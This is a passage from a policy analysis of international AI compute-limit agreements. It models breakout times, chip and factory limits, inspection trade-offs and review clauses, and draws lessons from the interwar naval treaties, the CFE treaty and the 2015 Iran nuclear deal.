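| Give access to models or rented computing | The buyer trusts the supplier not to cut it off or spy on it | Access, within minutes | The buyer considers it too unreliable to be worth much |

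**Factories.** In the earlier five-year projection, the weaker party's domestic output was the main reason the breakout margin was used up. If both parties instead held their annual additions at the first year's level, the stronger party would add 15 million H100-equivalents a year and the weaker one 800,000, including 300,000 imports. After five years, the weaker party's breakout time would be 7.6 months instead of 5.6, which would leave the stronger party a margin of less than three weeks. The stronger party would have 20 times as many chips as the weaker one, compared with 21 times without the limit. The weaker party would therefore give up its best route to independence for almost no improvement in its relative position, so it would want something in return.

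A limit on chip factories is slow to reverse, which gives the other side plenty of warning. It also means that if the weaker party's supplier breaks the deal, the weaker party couldn't replace the missing chips for years, so a binding promise on exports becomes much more important to it.

**Imports.** The agreement could instead let the weaker party import 800,000 new H100-equivalents a year, minus whatever it makes at home. It would then have less reason to expand its factories, because each extra chip they made would reduce its imports by one. But it might still prefer domestic chips, because no foreign government can embargo them. In the projection, its domestic output reaches 1 million in the second year. That exceeds the allowance, so the rule no longer limits its supply, and its rival's margin still disappears in the fourth year. The agreement would therefore also need to cap domestic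 output.

Chadefaux's distinction between benefits and capabilities suggests giving a party something useful that adds little to its power. Scher and colleagues propose offering countries access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses as an incentive to join an agreement. A party could use foreign models in its hospitals and offices without owning the chips that run them, and the supplier could disconnect it if it cheated. The party might still gain something useful for a breakout, for example by training its own model on the foreign model's answers.

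The supplier likes offering access to computers because Washington could switch it off, and the buyer distrusts it for the same reason. A government that has lived through several reversals of chip policy won't give up a factory in exchange for that access. Putting the computers in a third country might help, if the two sides could find one they both trust.

Delivering chips in instalments limits the supplier's loss if the buyer leaves the agreement early. For a buyer with 2 million chips, receiving a million more at signing would immediately cut its breakout time from 12 months to 8. If the extra chips arrived in five equal annual batches and the buyer left after two, its breakout time would be 10 months. This protection ends when the last batch arrives, because the buyer then has no further deliveries to lose.

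Chips that wear out could solve this. If 10% of the buyer's 2 million chips fail each year, delivering 200,000 a year keeps its stock constant and its breakout time at 12 months. The deliveries can then continue indefinitely without making the buyer stronger, and if they stop, its stock starts to shrink. This depends on estimating the failure rate accurately. If only 1% fail each year, the same deliveries cut the buyer's breakout time to 8.3 months in five years. The supplier should therefore deliver new chips only in exchange for failed ones of equal capacity.

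The buyer's concessions should come in stages too. If the buyer closes a factory in the first year and the supplier pays over ten years, the supplier has little reason to finish paying.

### Paying a state that could build

Spaniel (2019) argues in *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, a chapter of *Bargaining over the Bomb*, that concessions to a state that might build nuclear weapons can last because the state could still build them if the concessions stopped. If its rival would credibly attack first, or if building costs too much, the state doesn't build and gets no concessions. Otherwise, the rival offers concessions that reflect the value of the weapons programme, and the state accepts them. Both gain from this deal because it avoids the expense of building the weapons.

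As a simplified example, suppose the bomb would give the state another 20% of the disputed benefits each year from next year, and building it would cost two years' total benefits. With a discount factor of 0.95, the bomb is worth 3.8 years' benefits, so the state would build it if it got nothing for holding back. Paying the state about 9.5% of the benefits each year is enough to stop it, even if it could take one payment and then build. In total, the payments cost its rival about 1.9 years' benefits, half of what the rival would lose if the state built the bomb.

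The necessary payment rises as building gets cheaper. It would be about 15% a year if the cost of building fell by half, and about 17% if it fell by three quarters. Better chips and algorithms could likewise raise the payment needed to sustain an AI agreement, so a fixed payment that satisfied a party at signing might be too small a few years later.

As evidence, Spaniel's *Do Nuclear Agreements Work?* (2019) notes that more than five times as many states could build nuclear weapons as have done so. Agreements may explain part of that gap, but many of those states might never have wanted a bomb. Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012) lists Libya, South Korea and Australia as successes but doesn't treat such deals as the main reason nuclear weapons are rare. Libya is an awkward example because it gave up its programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO bombing helped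 rebels overthrow its leader. Other governments may have concluded that they should keep some ability to build nuclear weapons.

A state that expects to lose the ability to build nuclear weapons has a reason to build them while it can, as Stanford FSI's *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (2016) explains. In *Arms Negotiation, War Exhaustion, and the Credibility of Preventive War* (2015), Spaniel describes a similar window of opportunity, in which a rival can't credibly attack today but will be able to later. The state must build during that window or lose the concessions it would otherwise receive in the future.

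A strict freeze on chips can make an agreement less durable. Suppose one party can't replace or repair its chips and expects its breakout time to grow from 12 months to 20. That would reassure its rivals but also give them less reason to keep making concessions. The party might therefore break out in the first year, even though it would have accepted a stable deal. Allowing it to replace failed chips would preserve its bargaining power.

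The argument carries over to AI only if breakout isn't decisive. A country that faces a new nuclear power can still deter it and bargain with it. After a decisive breakout, there may be nothing left to bargain over, and no concession the rival would be willing to make beforehand would match what breakout offers. The rival would also have a much stronger reason to attack or race first. Spaniel's basic model assumes that the rival can see weapons being built, but a rival is less likely to see algorithms being developed than a large enrichment plant being built.

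Some spare capacity could still stabilise a deal about less decisive capabilities, such as advanced cyberweapons. It could also help with superintelligence if breakout were slow enough for others to stop it. In the running example, a party with a breakout time of 12 months keeps some bargaining power, and its rivals have five months more than they need to stop it. At 6 months, the same capacity gives rivals a reason to attack. Drafters should therefore aim for a range of breakout times, with a minimum to protect the rivals and a maximum to preserve the party's bargaining power.

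### When inspectors learn too much

All of these terms need inspectors, who have to look more closely as breakout gets faster. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is that inspections also reveal how to attack the country being inspected.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm secretly and another wants to monitor it. Monitoring has to be close enough to deter cheating, but it can't reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather use the information than keep the deal. If no level of monitoring satisfies both conditions, there is no agreement. Their online appendix shows that the main results still hold when both states can arm.

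Without this conflict, the parties could reach a deal however tempting it was to cheat, because they could allow more inspections. Gan's pause ended because inspections became too expensive. Coe and Vaynman treat the financial cost of inspections as trivial next to the cost of an arms race, so in their model more money wouldn't solve the problem.

Their condition for deterring a violator simplifies if we ignore its building costs and let breakout and detection happen at random, with known average times:

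longest detection time = breakout time ÷ (G/S − 1)

G is how much better off the violator would be if it succeeded than if it were caught, and S is the deal's total savings for both parties. If G is four times S, inspectors have to find a violation in an average of a third of the breakout time. The table applies this to the five-year projection.

| End of year | Longest detection time, no factory limit | Longest detection time, additions held at first-year level |
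|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.0 months | 4.0 months |
| 1 | 3.4 months | 3.4 months |
| 2 | 2.8 months | 3.0 months |
| 3 | 2.4 months | 2.8 months |
| 4 | 2.1 months | 2.6 months |
| 5 | 1.9 months | 2.5 months |

Suppose the weaker party's security services will accept inspections that find a violation in 2.5 months, but think faster ones would expose too many secrets. The deal then fails in the third year without the factory limit, but just survives all five years with it. Slowing the shift in power therefore also reduces how much the parties have to reveal to each other.

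Iraq shows how badly this conflict can end. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but obstructed the inspections that might have proved this. Saddam Hussein had reason to fear that inspections would expose his security arrangements. The office that had hidden the programmes also protected him, the United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

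The United States and the Soviet Union worked around the problem in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised it couldn't accept them on its own territory. The final treaty relied partly on a sensor, placed outside a missile factory, that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

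Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied accounted for almost 40% of world military spending over two centuries. The problem therefore arose in some very expensive rivalries, but it did not necessarily cause all of that spending.

AI data centres could be especially hard to inspect safely. They may hold valuable models, secret algorithms and military work in the same building, and a complete map of a country's chips would also identify targets for sabotage. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak secrets. They would start by giving inspectors continuous physical access to chips, while developing tamper-resistant on-chip mechanisms that could detect whether a chip was training a model or only running one. Like the missile sensor, such a mechanism could give inspectors this information without revealing everything else. Until it exists, the deal would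 need its most intrusive inspections, and the parties would trust each other least during that period.

An independent inspectorate could also limit what each party learns, but each party would have to believe the other hadn't infiltrated it. Better satellites and other remote sensors would reduce the need for visits.

What an agreement limits also matters. Coe and Vaynman point out that a ban on producing nuclear material is easier to inspect than a ban on turning it into weapons, because reactors and enrichment plants are large, few and slow, while weapons work is small, quick and easy to hide on a military base. Chip factories are more like reactors, and algorithm research is more like weapons work. Limiting factories would therefore require fewer visits to a country's most sensitive sites. But algorithms would keep improving, so the parties would still have to let inspectors into research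 labs or accept shrinking breakout times.

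## Learning from treaties whose balance of power changed

No international agreement has yet limited AI, so the best evidence on whether one could outlast a shift in power comes from older arms treaties. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran all set numerical limits that suited the balance of power at signing. All of them collapsed after that balance changed, though domestic politics was also a major cause.

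### Naval limits, 1922 to 1936

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 limited each country's total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023) reports that the three largest navies scrapped or cancelled 66 ships between them.

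Japan accepted 60% of American strength because it expected to do worse in a naval race. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the head of its navy, said that Japan was "simply not up to it". Katō also obtained a freeze on new fortifications and naval bases across much of the Pacific. The historian Roger Dingman explains in a U.S. Naval Institute article that an American fleet without forward bases would be weaker by the time it reached Japanese waters, so the freeze partly made up for the lower ratio. The deal is close to what Chadefaux recommends, because the two sides bargained over future power as well as ships.

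The treaty dealt with change mainly by providing for conferences. Any party could call one if it thought new circumstances had affected its security, and the United States had to convene one after eight years to consider technical developments. Either conference could amend the treaty only if all five parties agreed. The treaty would last at least until the end of 1936, and any party could end it for all five, on that date or later, by giving two years' notice.

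Competition soon moved to cruisers and submarines because the Washington treaty didn't limit their total tonnage (Arms Control Wonk, *Naval Treaties*, 2012). It also didn't cover aircraft carriers of 10,000 tons or less. The London treaty of 1930 closed both gaps for the three main naval powers, more than a year before the eight-year conference was due (text in NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*).

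Japan's navy wanted 70% of American strength in these smaller ships. It got 69.75% overall but only 60% in heavy cruisers, which admirals on both sides thought essential for winning a battle. To make the 60% ratio easier for Japan to accept, the United States agreed to finish its last three heavy cruisers slowly.

| Year | American heavy cruisers | Japanese heavy cruisers | Japan's share of American strength |
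|---|---|---|---|
| 1935 | 150,000 tons | 108,400 tons | 72% |
| 1936 | 160,000 tons | 108,400 tons | 68% |
| 1937 | 170,000 tons | 108,400 tons | 64% |
| 1938 | 180,000 tons | 108,400 tons | 60% |

The parties were due to meet in 1935 to negotiate a replacement treaty. Japan would have 72% by then and could expect to lose about four percentage points in each of the next three years, so the compromise that had made the 1930 treaty easier to sign also made it harder to renew.

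American shipbuilding was also changing. The United States had never built all the ships it was allowed, so Japan's relative position was better than it would have been under the treaty ratios. In 1934, Congress decided to build up to the limits within seven years, at a cost that TIME put at $750 million to $1 billion.

Japan gave notice to end the Washington treaty on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending it on the earliest possible date. According to *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Japan's government wanted to abolish the treaty's ratios and had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none agreed. A press report in Papers Past, New Zealand's online newspaper archive, quotes Japan's foreign ministry arguing that ships and aircraft had developed so much that the treaties no longer protected the country. Japan proposed the same upper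 limit for everyone. In *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, Hull (1934) replied that countries with different defensive needs should have equal security, not equal armaments. Japan's delegates walked out of the next conference in January 1936.

### Was Japan a declining party?

The timing fits Powell's model well, because Japan left just as its relative strength was about to fall. But leaving was a poor remedy because it also freed the United States, which could outbuild Japan several times over, from the treaty's limits. Carl Vinson, who chaired the House Naval Affairs Committee, had already promised to build five ships for every three that Japan laid down, according to Papers Past's *America and Japan*. Japan also didn't attack the United States until seven years after giving notice, whereas the declining party in Powell's model fights while it is still strong.

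Japanese politics explains more of the decision. An anti-treaty faction had wanted a 70% ratio since 1922, long before the cruisers in the table were planned. Its leader, Admiral Katō Kanji (not the Katō mentioned earlier), lost the argument over the 1930 treaty but then drove the treaty's supporters out of influential posts. Prime Minister Hamaguchi died months after an attempt on his life in 1930. Dingman adds that the ratios had become a measure of national status, and that after the Depression, governments began to see warship spending as good for the economy.

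The Japanese admirals also misjudged their rival. Maurer and Maurer argue that the admirals knew America had the money for a much larger fleet but doubted that its politicians would ever spend it. Fearon would count this as a mistake about the other side's resolve, not a commitment problem.

Shifting power explains the war better than it explains the end of the treaty. In the late 1930s, the Roosevelt administration ordered a fleet far larger than Japan could match. Japan's head start in shipbuilding gave it a brief advantage, which its leaders used to attack in 1941, before the new American ships were ready. The oil embargo gave them another reason to hurry.

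### What the escalator clauses did

The 1930 treaty let a party exceed its limits if a country outside the three-power agreement built ships that threatened its security. The party only had to notify the other two and explain why, and they could then make proportionate increases. In 1936, Britain used the clause to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers, about 27% more than its limit. The United States followed "very reluctantly", according to the New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936). Japan preferred to keep extra submarines, and Papers Past's *Japanese Navy* reports that it claimed 15,000 tons of them as the treaty expired.

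So the limits rose for all three countries because one of them worried about outsiders. The damage was small because the ships were old, and no country had to break or leave the treaty.

In March 1936, after Japan's walkout, the United States, Britain and France signed another treaty, which NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* reproduces. It no longer limited total tonnage but still restricted the size of individual ships. Its drafters handled change more carefully:

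- Battleship guns could be no larger than 14 inches, but the limit would rise automatically to 16 inches if any party to the Washington treaty refused to accept it by April 1937.
- If an outside power built a ship over the limits, a party could depart from them after three months of consultation aimed at keeping the departure small.
- A party could change its building programme because of new circumstances, but another party's construction within the limits didn't count as one.

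Japan never accepted the 14-inch gun limit, so the limit rose to 16 inches. By early 1938, Japan was refusing to say whether it was building battleships of more than 35,000 tons. Japanese naval circles defended the silence as indispensable to a country with a weaker navy, according to *Navy Strength* (Papers Past). That June, the three parties raised the tonnage limit to 45,000 tons, the First Lord of the Admiralty told Parliament (Hansard, 1938).

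The escalator clause worked as designed, but the raised limit was still far too low to match the *Yamato*, a ship of more than 60,000 tons that Japan had laid down the previous November. Parties can only invoke an escalator clause in response to what they know, so in an AI agreement it would work much better for a visible new data centre than for a secret improvement in algorithms.

### Did the treaty help the country that left it?

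In May 2026, before a Trump–Xi summit, *AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, argued that the United States should talk to China about AI but sign nothing. It says that when Japan left the naval treaties, the countries that had kept to them had organised their navies around limits their adversary no longer recognised. The institute fears that under an AI agreement, America would restrain its AI companies while China caught up.

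The naval evidence for this is weak. Japan announced its departure two years in advance and was still bound by the limits until the end of 1936, but the United States made little use of the warning. In 1936 it did not plan to reach even treaty strength until 1942, according to Arms Control Wonk, so the limits can't have held its navy back. The same article quotes Henry Stimson, who negotiated the 1930 treaty, blaming Congress and the president for the lack of ships. The freeze on Pacific bases is a better example for R Street, since the American admiral and historian Samuel Eliot Morison thought it had left Guam and the Philippines defenceless, though Congress might not have paid for those bases anyway.

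Planning around the limits hurt some navies but helped the American one. Dingman finds that the limits pushed American admirals to rethink carriers, submarines and long-distance operations, which helped them win the Pacific war. Britain's admirals grew more conservative. Japan's became so fixed on ratios and one decisive battle that they spent heavily on giant battleships and neglected intelligence and anti-submarine warfare.

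Dingman reports that historians now generally agree the treaties improved relations between the powers and saved money for a time. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites the Washington treaty's "relative success" as a reason to omit a withdrawal clause from an AI agreement, unless a country outside the agreement could realistically catch up. That is too generous to the naval treaty, which ended at the first date its text allowed. But it limited the most expensive weapons of the day for 14 years, which was a substantial achievement. An AI agreement that lasted as long could be very valuable if researchers used the time to make advanced AI safer.

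R Street's other example is more worrying. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. R Street thinks AI would be just as hard to check because it has "no equivalent of naval tonnage". That is largely true of algorithms, but inspectors can count chips.

### Conventional forces in Europe, 1990 to 2023

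In November 1990, the 16 members of NATO and the six remaining members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, usually called the CFE treaty. It was meant to make a surprise invasion impossible. Between the Atlantic and the Urals, each bloc could keep 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. The members of each bloc then divided its allowance among themselves.

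The Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991, before the treaty took effect, and the Soviet Union followed in December. Its successor states divided the Soviet allowance in May 1992. By 2004, all the Pact's other members had joined NATO.

| | Tanks allowed in 1990 | Tanks allowed in 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| NATO members | 20,000 | 26,850 |
| Soviet Union, then Russia | 13,150 | 6,400 |
| Other Warsaw Pact members | 6,850 | None left outside NATO |
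| Other former Soviet states in the treaty | Part of the Soviet Union | About 6,750 |

A treaty meant to ensure equality now allowed NATO's members about four times as many tanks as Russia, although nobody had raised a limit. NATO had far fewer tanks than it was allowed, but the treaty no longer guaranteed Russia anything like a balance.

The drafters had partly foreseen this. If a country announced that it was leaving its bloc or joining the other one, any party could call an extraordinary conference. A party could also withdraw with 150 days' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.

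At first the parties adapted well. They accepted the Soviet successor states as members in 1992. Russia then complained that separate limits on its northern and southern flanks left it too few forces in the Caucasus, where it was fighting in Chechnya, so the parties redrew the flank zone in 1996. By then they had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 pieces of equipment.

In 1999, the parties to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe signed an adapted treaty that replaced the bloc limits with separate ones for each country and territory. It would have solved the main problem, but it never entered into force. Russia had promised at the same summit to withdraw troops from Georgia and Moldova, and NATO's members refused to ratify the new treaty until the troops left. Russia ratified it in 2004 but kept troops in both countries.

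Russia suspended its participation in December 2007, though the treaty had no clause allowing this. It complained about NATO's expansion, American military plans in eastern Europe and the failure of NATO's members to ratify the adapted version. NATO's members stopped sending Russia data in 2011. Russia formally withdrew on 7 November 2023, more than a year and a half into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and NATO's members suspended the treaty the same day.

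Powell's model predicts the wrong timing here. Russia's power fell fastest in the 1990s, when it stayed in the treaty, and it suspended the treaty only after its economy had recovered. It probably stayed because it had little to gain by leaving. It couldn't afford more tanks, so it had no use for the right to build them, and it benefited from inspecting NATO's forces. It is also unsurprising that the two sides didn't fight over the treaty, since both had nuclear weapons.

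The collapse of the Warsaw Pact made the original limits obsolete, but a dispute over Georgia and Moldova kept them from being replaced. Western governments had good reason to insist that Russia keep its promise, but doing so left in force limits that everyone agreed no longer made sense and gave Russia an easy argument for leaving. An AI agreement that gave one allowance to an American-led group and another to a Chinese-led one could have the same problem if a major chip-making country changed sides.

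### The Iran deal, 2015 to 2025

The closest precedent for an AI agreement is the nuclear deal that Iran signed in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The American negotiators set out to lengthen Iran's breakout time to at least a year. In Iran Watch's *President Obama's NPR Interview on the Iran Nuclear Framework* (2015), Obama said the breakout time was then two to three months.

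To make a bomb, Iran would have to enrich uranium until about 90% of it was the isotope uranium-235, compared with 0.7% in nature. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units, and a simple version of the breakout calculation is

breakout time ≈ enrichment work still needed ÷ (number of centrifuges × work each does per year)

This formula has the same form as the earlier one for AI, with centrifuges in place of chips. Suppose a bomb takes 25 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, and each of Iran's first-generation centrifuges does 0.8 units of enrichment work a year. Producing that much from natural uranium would take about 4,800 units. Starting from uranium that Iran has already enriched for reactors would take far fewer.

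| Starting point | Work still needed | Centrifuges | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal, with plenty of reactor-grade uranium | 1,300 units | 10,000 | 2 months |
| Under the deal, with 300 kg of reactor-grade material | 3,900 units | 5,060 | 11.5 months |
| A bomb's worth of 60% uranium, with the deal's centrifuges | 60 units | 5,060 | 5 days |

These results are close to the official estimates, although those also allowed for the time needed to rearrange equipment. The results show why the deal limited both centrifuges and uranium. Cutting the centrifuges alone would have given a breakout time of about four months, and limiting the uranium stockpile alone would have given six. A chip limit that ignores existing models and algorithms would be similarly incomplete.

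Under the deal's sunset clauses, the cap of 5,060 centrifuges would end in January 2026, and the caps on the uranium stockpile and enrichment level in January 2031. Some monitoring would continue for 20 or 25 years. Obama acknowledged that by years 13 to 15, once Iran had advanced centrifuges, breakout times could have "shrunk almost down to zero". With centrifuges five times as fast and no stockpile limit, the formula gives a breakout time of about three and a half weeks.

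Obama argued that the deal was still worthwhile, because a future president would know much more about Iran's programme and have the same options for stopping it. That is a reasonable defence of buying time. The deal also let everyone see when Iran would become the rising party.

### Why the United States left early

President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, when international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was within the deal's limits. He called the sunset clauses unacceptable and also objected that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad.

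This could be a case of a declining party leaving before the shift, but the United States left remarkably early. Suppose that, as in the earlier worked example, Iran's chance of prevailing rises from 0.3 to 0.6 in 2031, and that leaving destroys a fifth of future benefits. At a discount factor of 0.95, the left side of Powell's test in 2018 is 0.8 × (0.513 × 0.6 − 0.3), or about 0.006, far below the 0.2 needed to break the deal. On these numbers, the United States should have waited until about 2030. Only a very patient government that expected to lose little by leaving would have left in 2018. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a loss of 5%, the left side is 0.215 and the deal fails at once.

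Britain, France and Germany faced the same sunset dates but stayed in the Iran nuclear deal after the United States left, which suggests that American politics mattered more than the expected shift. In April 2015, before negotiators had finished the text, the Republican governor Scott Walker promised to revoke the deal on his first day if he became president. The Senate had never ratified it, so a later president could leave without asking Congress. The sunset clauses gave opponents one of their best arguments, but many would have opposed the deal anyway.

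The US withdrawal brought the shift forward by more than a decade. Iran stayed within the limits for another year, then began exceeding them in steps. It had kept most of its dismantled centrifuges in storage, so it could reverse many of its concessions. In 2021, it started enriching uranium to 60%, and American officials later put its breakout time at one to two weeks.

In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. By then Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further.

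The last part of the Iran deal that mattered was the snapback, which let any party still in the deal restore United Nations sanctions if Iran seriously violated it. The sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so Russia or China couldn't block them with a veto. The snapback was due to expire on 18 October 2025. Britain, France and Germany triggered it seven weeks earlier, on 28 August, and the sanctions returned in late September. Iran, Russia and China rejected the move and declared the deal over in October.

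The approaching deadline clearly affected behaviour in this case. The Europeans had offered to postpone the snapback if Iran resumed talks and let inspectors back in, but without an extension they had to trigger it before the deadline or lose the option. A response that expires on a fixed date can force a confrontation just when negotiators need more time.

By June 2026, the United States and Iran were discussing a new accord during a tenuous ceasefire (i24NEWS, *US and Iran zero in on four nuclear issues*, 2026). Iran was still refusing to give up enrichment (Liebergen, *Iran's uranium enrichment explained*, 2026). Even if a new deal restored every limit from 2015, it would not fully restore the old balance, because Iran's engineers now know how to build and run much better centrifuges.

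## Writing review, adjustment and exit clauses

The 1999 revision of the treaty on conventional forces in Europe would have corrected the treaty's outdated limits, but it never took effect because every member had to ratify it. An AI agreement could run into the same problem much sooner, since breakout times may change within a year or two. Its drafters therefore need to decide at the start how its limits can be revised.

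### How long the agreement should last

In a random sample of 234 agreements registered with the United Nations, most had a fixed term, including more than 80% of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones (Koremenos, *(Re)discovering the continent*, 2016). According to Koremenos's *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), states use fixed terms more when the future is uncertain and they dislike risk, and less when renegotiating is expensive.

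A fixed term can make a promise more believable, because a state may be able to keep a promise for five years that it would inevitably break within thirty. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, cites the 1962 International Coffee Agreement, which divided the export market into quotas. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, but many African producers were growing fast and wanted room to expand. Both sides could agree on temporary quotas because they expected to bargain again. Later agreements changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%.

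The coffee agreements survived a shift in power, but coffee is a much easier case than AI because a good harvest couldn't give any country a decisive advantage over Brazil. The quotas also broke down in 1989, as the Cold War was ending. Koremenos counts the end of the cartel as a success because the United States had supported the cartel to keep Latin American economies stable and no longer needed to.

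Fixed terms may speed up negotiations too. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements without a fixed term took twice as long to negotiate. The longer a deal will last, the more each side gains by holding out for better terms, which would explain the difference. But states may choose permanent rules for subjects that are harder to negotiate anyway. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that an agreement's duration also depends on the existing laws and institutions around it.

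How an agreement ends matters as much as how long it lasts. The 1991 START treaty on American and Soviet nuclear weapons had a 15-year term, which the parties could extend by five years at a time. They let it expire in December 2009 before its successor was ready, so for more than a year the United States couldn't inspect Russian nuclear forces. New START, which replaced it, had a ten-year term and allowed only one extension, of up to five years. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. An AI agreement should continue inspections for a while after its limits lapse, because that is when each side will most want to know what the other is doing.

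Finke surveys eight arms-control and environmental treaties and recommends a five-year term for an agreement that limits training. None of the eight specifies when the whole treaty will have achieved its purpose and should end. Their exit clauses mostly cover states that want to leave before then.

Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing an AI limit by four criteria, in order of importance: how accurately they track the danger, how much sovereignty they leave to states, how easily inspectors can verify them and whether they have worked before. A fixed date is easy to verify and has plenty of precedent, but AI may be no safer by then. Progress in safety research would track the danger more accurately, but experts don't agree on how much is enough. The parties could also wait for a period without AI accidents, but somebody who wanted to keep the limits could stage an accident.

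Finke would therefore postpone the decision. A new organisation would spend the five years working out conditions, and the parties would then decide whether to accept them. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. This is a reasonable way to decide when to loosen a limit, but falling breakout times usually call for a tighter one. It also gives a lot of power to any party that wants the agreement to end, because an extension needs every party's consent.

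### Review dates and the rising party

In the five-year projection for two unequal parties, the breakout margin against the weaker one fell from 5 months to 0.2 in three years, then went negative. A five-year term would therefore end almost two years too late. Scher and colleagues would hold a review conference every three years, and the first would meet with less than a week of margin left. Their draft also restricts research, which should slow the decline, and they concede that three years may be too long. A rough rule for choosing the interval is

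longest gap between reviews ≈ (margin ÷ margin lost per year) − time needed to agree on a change and carry it out

If an agreement has a margin of 5 months, loses 1.8 months of it each year and takes a year to change, its reviews should be no more than about 1.8 years apart.

However, a scheduled review gives the rising party a date on which to demand more. If its new factories will open next spring, it will want to negotiate next summer, and the declining party will want to finish the talks before then. The declining party can foresee this at signing, so the prospect of the review may give it a reason to leave early.

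Leaving out the reviews would also have a drawback. Meyer (2010), in *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, argues that a state which expects to become more powerful gives up something valuable when it accepts terms that are hard to escape, so the others may have to make concessions to get its signature. A rising party would likewise want more at the start if it could never reopen the terms.

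The economist Bård Harstad's *Incomplete Contracts in Dynamic Games* (2010) models countries that can agree on their emissions but not on how much to invest in clean technology. A country that has invested can cut its emissions cheaply, so the others will ask it to cut more in the next negotiation. Countries expect this, so they invest too little, especially if the agreement is short or about to expire. Harstad's *The Dynamics of Climate Agreements* finds that this hold-up problem can make a short-term agreement worse than none.

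In an AI agreement, hold-up could lead parties to invest too little in software that gets more useful work out of permitted chips, and too much in chip factories. Like clean technology, such software makes a strict limit easier to live with, which weakens its owner's bargaining position. A chip factory makes leaving the agreement more attractive, so its owner can demand more.

Suppose two parties renegotiate from scratch and split the bargaining surplus evenly. One of them could spend 3 on software that would make the deal worth 5 more to it. After the next negotiation it would keep only 2.5 of that gain, so it doesn't buy the software. It could also spend 3 on a factory that would make leaving worth 10 more. That would add 5 to what it gets from the talks, so it builds the factory even if it never intends to leave. If its rival does the same, the gains cancel out and each has wasted 3.

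Harstad's solution is to let commitments continue until the parties agree on new ones. "Ideally, the commitments should not expire, but rather be frequently renegotiated," according to PVBuzz's report of his work. In the example, the software's owner would then keep the full 5, because it would have that much even if the talks failed. The owner of a factory kept idle by the existing limits could not use it to demand more. This works only if staying under the old limits is better for the owner than leaving. If the factory makes leaving more attractive, the owner can again use it to demand more.

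A coming deadline affects slow investments the most. Eichner and Kollenbach's *Participation and duration of environmental agreements: Investment lags matter* finds that countries underinvest in technology with a long lead time during the last period of a contract, but not in technology they can install quickly. A party that wants a new chip factory to influence a review in year three might have to start building it in year one. Battaglini and Harstad's *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (2016) finds that hold-up can also help by making joining more attractive, because only large coalitions commit to long agreements that avoid it.

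A review could also start early, either at a party's request or when a measurement crosses an agreed threshold. If any party can request one, the rising party will choose the moment that suits it best. A trigger based on a measurement is harder to exploit, provided that neither side controls the measurement.

### Schedules, formulas and discretion

Drafters can let some limits change automatically. Suppose an agreement allows two equal parties 2.5 million H100-equivalents each. As in the five-year projection, a breakout takes four months of preparation plus 16 million chip-months of computing, detection takes four months and response takes three. Algorithmic efficiency normally triples each year, but a research ban slows this progress to a quarter of its usual rate, so the computing needed for a breakout falls by about 24% a year.

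| End of year | Computing needed, in chip-months | Response window with 2.5 million chips | Limit that would keep the window at 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 16 million | 7.4 months | 3.2 million |
| 1 | 12.2 million | 5.9 months | 2.4 million |
| 2 | 9.2 million | 4.7 months | 1.8 million |
| 3 | 7.0 million | 3.8 months | 1.4 million |

By the end of the third year, the response window is shorter than the detection time, although neither party has added a chip. The last column comes from

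limit = computing needed ÷ (minimum window + response time − preparation time)

A treaty could print that column as a fixed schedule, so that everyone would know the limits in advance and nobody could dispute them later. But the forecast behind the schedule might be wrong. If algorithms improved at half their normal rate instead of the forecast quarter, the window would fall to just under four months after two years, even if both parties followed the schedule. At a tenth of the normal rate, the window would be about eight months, and both parties would have given up chips they could safely have kept.

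The treaty could instead include the formula, with inputs that are updated over time. The limits would then follow actual progress, but the parties would have to agree on how much computing a breakout takes, which nobody knows precisely. A third option is to let a committee set the limits. It could consider evidence that doesn't fit into a formula, but the parties would have to trust its judgement. The best arrangement is probably to have a formula set the limits and an expert panel estimate the computing needed for a breakout.

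### Who decides the rest

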